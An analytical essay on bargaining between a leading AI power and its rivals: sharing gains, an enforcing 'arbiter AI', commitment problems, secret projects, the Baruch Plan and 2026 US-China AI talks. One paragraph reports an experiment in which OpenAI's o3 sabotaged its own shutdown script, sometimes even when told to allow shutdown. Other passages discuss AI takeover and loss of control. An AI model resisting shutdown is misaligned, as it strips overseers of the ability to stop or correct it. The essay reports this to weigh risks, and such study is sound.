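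If Tegmark is right, the same danger rules out a powerful arbiter. He instead wants each country to ban AI that it can't control, out of self-interest, as it already bans unsafe medicines. Both countries would still build "tool AI", which people can control, and could later press other countries to adopt the same rules. This plan requires little trust, but it works only if both governments think the danger is very high. The same is true of pacing without an agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

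Amodei thinks there is a real risk that AI will turn against people, but he rejects the claim that theory shows this to be inevitable or even probable. His answer is the buffer. In the example, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% risk of catastrophe, so it wins safely 49% of the time. Suppose it spends part of its lead on safety and cuts the risk to 10%. If its chance of winning falls to 60%, it wins safely 54% of the time, so the delay is worthwhile. If its chance falls to 50%, it wins safely 45% of the time and would have done better not to delay.

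The leader also needs a buffer against competitors at home. A company that is years ahead of China may be only a month ahead of another American company. Amodei wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest rules. *AI 2040* predicts that whoever wins will have little lead and will not slow down alone. If so, the leader will have almost no buffer.

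Dodge and Hochberg leave this problem unresolved. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when it was told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is starting to act to protect itself, but they recommend going as fast as possible. The test was contrived and doesn't show that a future system would escape, but anyone who takes it seriously should count the danger as a drawback of speed.

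### Who would do the sharing?

Whether the leader would share after winning also depends on who is in charge then. According to *AI 2040*, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. These AIs would present them with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

The scenario's creators guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this. The four may be going ahead because each considers himself the "lesser evil" compared with Xi Jinping or the other chief executives. In a later post, Tegmark writes that some people who work on AI safety reason similarly. They believe superintelligence is inevitable, so they want their own group to build it.

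This reasoning is sound if the only alternative is someone worse. But if four company heads each think they would use the power best, at least three are mistaken, and none can easily tell whether they are one of those who are. An American company may well be right that it would rule better than the Chinese government. That would be a reason to keep ahead of China, but not to race other American companies that could say the same.

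Amodei acknowledges much of this. He lists democracies, AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party among those who might use AI to seize power. One of his main fears about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He proposes legal limits on the domestic use of AI weapons and surveillance, and outside checks on AI companies. Such limits could make a democracy's promise to share more believable, but only if they were strong enough before its victory to survive it. Otherwise, the people they were meant to restrain might be able to ignore them afterwards.

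### When is winning first the better choice?

The table shows the smallest share a risk-neutral leader would accept from an arbiter that works 90% of the time. Every failure counts as zero, except that the leader in the last row dislikes its rival's control as much as it values its own.

| Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | What else the leader believes | Smallest share it would accept |
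|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Nothing further | No share is enough |
| 95% | 5% | There is a 20% chance that a few people at home would seize the victory | 80% |
| 95% | 30% | Nothing further | 74% |
| 70% | 30% | Nothing further | 54% |
| 70% | 30% | The rival's rule would be worse than a catastrophe | 66% |

Winning first makes sense for a leader that is far ahead, confident it can control its AI, and sure of its own institutions. If the leader has serious doubts about any of these, some arbiter is preferable, provided the rival will accept the terms.

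The last row reflects a disagreement about whether permanent authoritarian rule is a greater danger than loss of control, which one commenter on *The Hopium Wars* called crucial. A leader that fears its rival's rule more than loss of control will take larger risks to prevent that rule. Current Affairs questions that fear, arguing that repression inside China would not by itself threaten the United States. Amodei answers that a government with a large lead in AI could dominate other countries as well as its own citizens.

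A leader's own intentions matter as much as these fears. Suppose it sincerely plans to give its rival 30% after winning, and an arbiter would guarantee the same division. The leader should then choose whichever route is more likely to produce that division. In the table's first row, its chance of winning safely is about 90%, the same as the arbiter's chance of working, so it has no strong reason to prefer either. In the fourth row, its chance of winning safely is 49%, so it should choose the arbiter. If it still refuses, it may distrust the arbiter more than it admits, or want to share with the rival's people but not their government, but the rival will probably conclude that it never meant to share.

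## Would a leader that had agreed keep its word?

A rival that doubts the leader's promise to share after winning has much the same reason to doubt that the leader would keep a treaty. The leader might sign in good faith and still break the treaty a year later, once it is strong enough to gain by doing so.

Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone if the town had an effective sheriff, but without one, neither can believe the other's promise. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain a bargain by punishing whoever cheats, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the one who shot him. Similarly, a threat to resume racing deters the leader only if the rival could still race after the leader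 had cheated.

### When power shifts too fast

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars, coups and long civil wars to one mechanism. A party that is growing stronger has to promise its opponent enough to prevent an attack now. But the opponent knows that once the party is stronger, it won't settle for less than it could take by force. If power shifts fast enough, the largest promise the opponent can believe is too small, so the opponent attacks while it still can.

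In symbols, L<sub>0</sub> and R<sub>0</sub> are what the leader and the rival could each secure by force today, and L<sub>1</sub> is what the leader could secure by force next year. T is the total value they have to divide, and δ is the weight they give to next year compared with today. Bargaining fails when

δ·L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>0</sub> > T − (L<sub>0</sub> + R<sub>0</sub>)

The left side is the growth in the leader's power. The right side is the gain from peace, which is what remains after each party gets as much as it could by fighting.

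Suppose the total is 100. If the two sides fought today, the leader could expect 60 and the rival 30, and the fight would destroy 10. Next year the leader's AI will be so much better that it could take 95. Assume nearly all the value lies further in the future, so δ is close to 1 and this year's resources are too small to matter. Bargaining fails because the leader's power grows by 35 while peace saves only 10. The rival can expect 30 if it attacks now, but if it waits, the leader will have no reason to leave it more than 5 next year.

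Both sides would prefer a peaceful division of 65 to 35, and the leader would promise one, but the rival has no reason to believe the promise. To make up the difference in advance, the leader would have to hand over something worth at least 25 that it couldn't take back a year later. That would be difficult, because a leader that can take 95% of everything can also take back most of what it hands over.

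The rival can reason this way without expecting an attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its opponent is stronger. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems, even more than secrecy, create a significant risk of war.

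The example depends on a very large shift in a single year. If the leader could take only 70 next year instead of 95, the rival could count on getting 30, and the two could keep the peace without an enforcer. Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing deal works similarly, by keeping the lead constant. The commitment problem is therefore worst if AI progress is sudden and the leader keeps the results to itself.

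### What is it worth to be bound?

If the parties install an arbiter before the shift, the leader can no longer take 95 next year, so the rival can believe a promise of 35. Any division that gives the leader between 60 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting today.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to bind oneself can be an advantage in bargaining. He cites a company's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but few people would lend to one they couldn't take to court. A leader that others can hold to its word can likewise ask for more in return. In the example, it gets an average of 60 if it can't bind itself and has to fight, and up to 70 if it can bind itself.

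Powell compares such an agreement to arbitration between two companies in a contract dispute. If the arbitrator is about as likely as a court to favour each side, both gain by saving the cost of a trial. But if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, the companies gain little from arbitration.

Truly binding arbitration could settle even disputes over things that nobody can divide. Powell points out that both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war, because it would spare them the losses from fighting. This also applies to risk-seeking parties, such as the pair in an earlier example whose demands no division could satisfy. They could let an arbiter draw lots, with a 70% chance that the leader gets everything, and avoid the damage a race might do. Few governments would want to stake their existence on a draw, but those that race for dominance are already doing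 something similar. The loser would have a strong reason to keep its share, so the arbiter would have to be in place before the draw.

The leader gains by binding itself only if it thinks the rival will attack. If the rival can't attack, or hesitates for too long, the leader can wait and take 95. A risk-neutral leader offered 70 should sign only if it thinks the rival is at least 71% likely to attack this year. Many leaders would put the chance much lower, especially if an attack could start a nuclear war.

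### Before the arbiter is running

An arbiter can't enforce the agreement to build it. Until it is strong enough, either side can still break away.

Suppose the agreement promises the leader 60%, and breaking away will give it either everything or nothing. A risk-neutral leader does better by breaking away if its chance of success is above 60%. A leader with square-root utility does better by breaking away only if that chance is above 77%, because √0.6 is about 0.77.

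That chance falls as the arbiter takes over more of the world's AI chips. Suppose it falls steadily from 95% before the parties have replaced any chips to 5% when they have replaced them all. The table shows what share of the chips the parties must replace before breaking away stops being worthwhile. The success rates in the third row apply only if breaking away doesn't cause a catastrophe.

| Situation | Chips replaced before a risk-neutral leader stays | Chips replaced before a square-root leader stays |
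|---|---|---|
| The leader is promised 60% by a perfect arbiter | 39% | 19% |
| The arbiter has only a 90% chance of working | 46% | 28% |
| Breaking away has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe | 10% | None |
| The agreement promises the leader 70% | 28% | 13% |

The early phase is the most dangerous because the leader still has almost all its strength and the arbiter has almost none. If the agreement lasts through that phase, each further replacement makes it safer.

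A leader with a 95% chance of winning would have no honest reason to sign for 60%. One that sincerely preferred 60% to racing should still prefer it the day after signing, unless signing has improved its chances of winning. It may have, because the rival might stop racing, show inspectors where its data centres are and relax its guard. If the leader has a 55% chance in an open race but a 70% chance in a surprise breakaway, a risk-neutral leader could sign intending to cheat. The square-root leader would keep the agreement, because it prefers a 60% share to any chance of winning below about 77%. A risk-averse leader is therefore more trustworthy while the arbiter is being installed, as well as willing to accept a smaller share.

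Fearon describes this kind of temptation as a first-strike advantage. Let p<sub>f</sub> be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if it is attacked. If both sides are risk-neutral and fighting costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, no peaceful division can last without an enforcer when

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

For example, if the leader would win 70% of the time by striking first but 40% if its rival struck first, peace would require the two sides' combined costs of fighting to be at least 30% of the prize. Powell treats this as another shift in power because, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a side that doesn't strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

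Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and the issue mattered only late in the crisis. This example is less reassuring about AI, because governments would have had little time to get used to the new weapons before they had to decide.

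### Replacing chips in step

In *AI 2027*, both countries replace their chips on the same schedule. Suppose the leader has 70 units of computing power and the rival has 30. If the leader replaced its chips first, it would be level with the rival after 40 units, and the rival could then refuse to start. If the rival went first, it would be defenceless while the leader was still at full strength.

If each side instead replaces a tenth of its original chips every month, the leader keeps its advantage over the rival while both grow weaker relative to the arbiter. After three months the leader has 49 units, the rival has 21 and the arbiter has 30, so the rival and the arbiter together already have slightly more than the leader. After five months the arbiter alone has 50 units and the leader has 35. (Computing power is only a rough guide to strength, since the leader may also have better software.)

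Small steps also limit what either side can gain by skipping one. They do little to reduce the leader's temptation to break away at the beginning, when it still has all 70 units. Until the arbiter takes over, the parties could reduce that temptation with the kind of mutual vulnerability that *AI 2040* proposes.

The parties could also give the arbiter every new chip, instead of starting with the old ones. According to Forethought, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 under the AI Futures Project's plan. Today's chips would then be about 1% of the total, and the arbiter would have the rest without anyone giving up chips they already had. The parties would still have to guard the arbiter during its first months and stop each other from seizing the chip factories.

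### Why realists expect defection

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by competition for power and security, would expect the leader to break the agreement. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer go further and expect great powers to seek dominance whenever they can, because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. On this view, a leader that felt weak might accept limits but would drop them once it felt strong enough to do without them.

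The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) takes a similar position on AI, arguing that races over technology are really about politics and that the United States and China have fundamentally opposed aims for the world order. Friedman adds that a common danger doesn't settle which country keeps the lead. Washington is likely to reject terms that let China catch up, but Beijing would see terms that preserve a decisive American advantage as containment.

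Powell's reading of the Second World War gives this argument some support. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s. It went to war after becoming more certain of them, because it had concluded that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. If the leader and its rival have aims as incompatible as those, inspections that help them understand each other could make a deal less likely. But nobody could have offered Britain an enforceable settlement, and Powell suggests that the inability to make binding commitments could itself explain such wars.

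Fearon replies to Waltz that the absence of a world government doesn't explain war by itself. War is costly, so realists also have to show why the two sides can't find a bargain that both prefer. Once the arbiter was running, it would supply the missing authority, so Waltz's argument gives no reason to expect successful defection after that point. But the leader would have to give up some of its strength earlier, while the parties still had no authority above them, which is the condition realists describe. Fearon's reply therefore does little to show that the leader would let the parties finish the arbiter.

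*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI is harder to govern than the weapons countries have successfully controlled, finding conditions less favourable for AI on most of the eight dimensions it compares. It also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on limiting such weapons. These comparisons are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that nuclear treaties can be copied. The paper's "Tragedy Index" ranks transformative AI above climate change and nuclear weapons, but the scores are Dasdan's own judgements. The paper also works out when the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, but it leaves open what outside sanctions could add, and imposing them would be an arbiter's main contribution.

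A deal can also fail because keeping the peace costs too much. Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list "costs of peace" among four reasons why rational states might fight. Powell explains that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If a standoff over data centres used up 15% of everything the two sides had, a fight that destroyed 10% and settled the matter could seem the smaller loss. A shared enforcer could lower the cost of deterrence, because neither side would need to maintain its own means of destroying the other's chips.

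### Could a secret project overtake the arbiter?

The leader might also stay in the agreement while secretly building an AI strong enough to defeat it. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be too slow. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

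In one branch of its analysis, the AI Futures Project gives a secret project the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the secret project would have about 0.5% as much computing power as open research. Even if a single project had all of the 1.5% of chips that the group estimates are untraceable, it would have 3 million, or about 3% as much as open research.

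Enough chips for a project like this have already escaped official controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The smugglers were evading American export controls, not a treaty China had signed, and many of the chips may be in ordinary commercial use. The estimate also doesn't show how many chips two governments searching together would miss, because these chips only had to escape one government's records.

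A leader may find it easier to hide research inside declared data centres than in hidden ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how much computing time each job uses and what it is for. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They think basic disclosures would be too easy to manipulate under the pressure of a real slowdown, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. Across 200 million H100s, a 6% error would be 12 million chips, 24 times as many as in the secret project above. The parties therefore need to audit declared sites at least as carefully as they search for hidden ones.

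All these estimates assume that powerful AI will continue to need a lot of computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this need as one of the main reasons that monitoring computing hardware is promising. A secret project might need far less computing power if it found a much more efficient design, perhaps one closer to the human brain. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps of this kind have been rare. That is a fair reason not to expect one in any particular year, but a weaker reason to expect none during an agreement that has to last for decades. Larsen acknowledges that the group remains substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members' intuitions differ.

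Openness can also help a secret project, because its staff can use the latest published methods without having to discover them. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by having the open projects improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden site can't copy. By the same reasoning, a ban on large AI projects could make small secret ones more dangerous. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would matter little if the arbiter had hundreds of millions, but it might be decisive if the parties had dismantled the chip industry and let the arbiter fall behind.

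Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Suppose a risk-neutral leader with a 60% share would gain everything if its secret project succeeded and lose everything if it failed. It would need a better than 60% chance of success to try. If failure only reduced its share to 50%, it would need a better than 20% chance. Governments might well choose the lighter penalty to avoid a war, so an arbiter that reliably imposed the heavier one would deter more cheating, but it would also do far more harm if it wrongly accused someone.

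### New governments and growing leads

The leader that signs an agreement may not be the one that has to carry it out. Powell cites one Congress's inability to bind the next as an example of a commitment problem. A new president could call off the installation, much as Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. If there is a 10% chance each year that a government that would withdraw takes power, the chance of this happening is 27% during a three-year installation and about 5% during a six-month one.

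Even a government that wants to keep its word may not control everyone who could break the agreement. Powell describes how countries can end up at war because groups inside them can't commit to sharing power. A military command or an AI company that expected to lose its influence to the arbiter might try to sabotage the installation. The arbiter can hold a new government or a rebellious general to the agreement only once it is running.

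A growing lead has much the same effect as a new government. Suppose the leader sincerely accepts a 60% share when its chance of winning is 55%, but the arbiter is delayed and that chance rises by five percentage points a year. After one year, a risk-neutral leader has no reason to stay in the agreement. A leader with square-root utility, which makes it risk-averse, would stay for about four and a half years.

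The parties could raise the leader's share as it grew stronger, but this would bring back the problem Powell describes. To satisfy a risk-neutral leader with an 80% chance of success, they could leave the rival at most 20%. A rival that could expect 30% by fighting today would foresee this and attack.

They could instead stop the lead from growing by making research public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, warns that this would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and its companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. Cotra, who works at METR, expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits. Full openness would make the leader's promise more believable, but the leader would lose much of its bargaining power before it had an arbiter to protect its share.

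Growth in computing power can weaken a finished arbiter too. Forethought estimates that under the AI Futures Project's plan, computing power would grow another hundredfold between 2033 and 2040. An arbiter that started with half the world's computing power and received no new chips would have about half of one percent after a hundredfold increase. To prevent this, the parties would have to give the arbiter a fixed share of each year's new chips, and the leader would have to accept never outgrowing it.

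## What have leading states and companies done so far?

The closest any leading state or company has come to offering an arbiter was in 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed handing control of the technology to an international authority.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted the basic plan for an international atomic authority. They doubted that inspectors could police national uranium mines and nuclear plants, because the same materials can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The authority would therefore own or manage the dangerous plants itself and license national governments to do only safe work, such as research with medical isotopes. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory,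 the others would notice and would have plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. This rule would have bound the United States too, since it also had a veto.

The United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and finished transferring its knowledge only after the authority and its penalties were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

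| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | The authority takes control of dangerous materials and plants | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
| Who runs the plants | The authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | The Security Council, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the Council's veto unchanged |

Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Neither plan had both countries give up their advantages at the same pace, as the United States and China do with their chips in *AI 2027*. In 1948 the Soviet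 Union offered to bring a ban and inspections into force together, but it still rejected international ownership.

Soviet officials also objected that the authority would interfere in their economy. Since most UN members sided with the United States, an authority without a veto could look like American control. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council.

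### Did the United States mean it?

Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stressed how heavily American officials relied on their monopoly, which they expected to last. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blamed both governments for the failure, since neither would take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reason to doubt that better terms would have worked. In August 1945, months before the United States made its offer, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

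Some of the disagreement about the Baruch Plan comes from treating the American government as if it had a single motive. Lilienthal's group wanted international control and disliked Baruch's changes, while others probably saw the plan as a way to blame Moscow for an arms race. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

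The United States' actions while the plan was under discussion are better evidence than its officials' statements. It kept making bombs, and on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, it tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Truman wrote to Baruch that month that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. In August he signed a law that restricted sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

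The offer may still have been sincere, since a government that wanted the authority would also have had reason to keep its bombs until the authority worked. But because the United States would have surrendered its bombs last, it gave up almost nothing by making the offer, and because the Soviet Union refused, nobody learned whether the United States would have gone through with it.

How much officials valued the lead also depended on how long they expected it to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, but it took four. By the consent condition, someone who believed Groves should have demanded far more in exchange for consent than someone who believed Bush and Conant.

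The authority would have been a weaker enforcer than an arbiter AI. It would have had no forces of its own, so punishing a great power would still have required other governments to choose war. An arbiter might remove that weakness, but it would strengthen the Soviet objection, because a country that expects to be outvoted has more to fear from an enforcer that always carries out its decisions.

### Institutions that the leader can leave

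The United States never gave up its bombs, but it did accept other limits after the war. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explained why in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars have treated other states. A winner can dominate the others, abandon them or build institutions that limit what it can do to them. Ikenberry called the third option strategic restraint. The winner gives up some immediate gains, but weaker states cooperate willingly, and the institutions may keep serving the winner's interests after its power has declined.

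The United States produced nearly half of the world's industrial output in 1945, and it expected that share to fall as other countries rebuilt. It helped found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1949 it promised through NATO to defend Western Europe. These institutions gave its allies regular ways to influence American policy, and its open political system let them see what the government was doing. Ikenberry argues that democracies are better at this kind of restraint because others find their promises easier to believe.

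This is close to the insurance argument for an arbiter. It also implies that a leader should sign early, while it is strong enough to shape the terms.

The main criticism is that the institutions never bound the United States very tightly. Randall Schweller, reviewing the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), argued from a realist position that shared fear of the Soviet Union explains the cooperation better. The United States followed the rules when they suited it. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central part of the postwar monetary system. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval.

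The postwar settlement is a poor precedent for an arbiter, though a defender of Ikenberry could reply that partial restraint can still be useful and that the alliances outlived the Soviet Union. The United States could ignore or leave the settlement's institutions, and it had a veto or a large share of the votes in the most important ones. The settlement also bound it mainly to its friends, while the Soviet Union, the only country that could challenge it, stayed outside most of these arrangements.

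### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then stopped for about two years.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI between their countries at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reported that, ahead of the talks, a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke thought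 the talks should have the modest aim of helping each country understand the other's fears well enough to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the officials had met by the time Xi reached Washington in late September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China's position was the same.

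At the summit, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their written records largely match, but they use different names for the technology. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says the two leaders agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list, still calls it AI and puts the dialogue and channel seventh.

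People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. A government gives up very little by agreeing to such a channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

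### What happened in Shenzhen?

The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. It included Trump's remarks on relations in general and on Taiwan, but none on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

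The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

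Three days before the meeting, however, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced chip that American companies may sell to China, and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. These measures cost both countries money, and each makes one side less dependent on the other, which is what one would expect from governments preparing to compete for a long time.

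The meeting's warmth is also a weak guarantee. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his assurance does not bind either leader's successor.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain doesn't have the most capable AI, so it would give up much less than the United States by signing. The independent checks could be a heavy burden on the leader, depending on who carried them out and what they could inspect.

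None of these measures creates a joint enforcer, and the principle the three governments share could make one harder to build. If people must decide on every major military action, an arbiter AI couldn't use force against a violator by itself. It might still switch off a violator's chips, but a government could call that an attack. The parties would have to argue that they had exercised human control when they agreed on the arbiter's rules, and it's far from clear that Xi, Trump or Burnham would accept that argument.

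### How a company's choice differs

In September, the heads of four American AI companies publicly supported slower development. They had less to bargain with than a president, because a company can't guarantee that it will still control its AI when it wins the race.

A leading AI developer's government may take control of it. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. A government would have a much stronger reason to step in if a company's technology could overpower other countries.

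Suppose a company has the leader's usual 70% chance of winning, but there is a 40% chance that its government would then seize what it had built. Its chance of winning and keeping what it built is 42%. The smallest share it would accept under an arbiter falls from 70% to 42% if it is risk-neutral, and from 49% to 18% if it has square-root utility. These figures assume that the company could keep its share under the arbiter. If the government were just as likely to seize that share, the minimum would return to its original level. Fear of its own government therefore gives a company a reason to sign only if the arbiter can protect it from that government, and the government is unlikely to allow such an arbiter unless it is a party to the deal.

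Competitors can also buy much of what makes a company the leader. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that slows down may lose customers, investors and researchers who want to work on the strongest models. A country that slows down may lose some scientists, but it keeps its territory, army and power to tax.

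Coming second is less dangerous for a company than for a state, which may have no fallback. A company that comes second can still earn large profits, its founders can sell their shares, and its staff can find work elsewhere. An arbiter is therefore less valuable to a company as insurance, but a company should also need less protection before it is willing to slow down.

Shareholders may sue directors who give away value for no good reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have more room than most companies to accept a smaller share of the future, because both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. American antitrust law limits their ability to agree on that share with each other, since it forbids competitors to divide a market or agree to limit output. The law is more lenient towards joint research, so companies might be able to build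 an arbiter together lawfully but still break the law by using it to enforce a division of the future between them. States that sign a treaty do not face this antitrust problem.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

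This promise requires OpenAI to act only if it has fallen behind, when it has the least to lose by stepping aside. If another project is more likely than not to succeed within two years, OpenAI's own chance of coming first is probably below 50%. The promise could still help a different leader, because a leader whose nearest rival stepped aside could spend more time on safety.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project met the conditions of its promise to step aside, and companies rarely think that a competitor is both safer and more likely to succeed. The promise doesn't guarantee OpenAI a share of anything in return. It also doesn't cover what happens if two companies each think that the other should step aside.

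OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in October 2025, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce this part of it. Although several companies have predicted AGI within a few years, there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever checked whether a competitor meets the trigger, or that the promise has changed what OpenAI does.

OpenAI dropped a more measurable promise when it restructured. When it began to take outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. This resembled a resource-satiable company committing itself to a limited share while the prize was still remote. In 2025, as reaching the cap became a real possibility, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter. The non-profit may still end up with a great deal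 of money.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it gave up the unconditional form of this commitment, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. This is the usual argument for an enforcer. The decision also shows that a company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

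### The calls for pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the US government require tests for dangerous abilities and block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

The September essay went further and called for slowing AI development itself. It described action at three levels: within each company, among companies and governments, and worldwide with China included. Its proposals included placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

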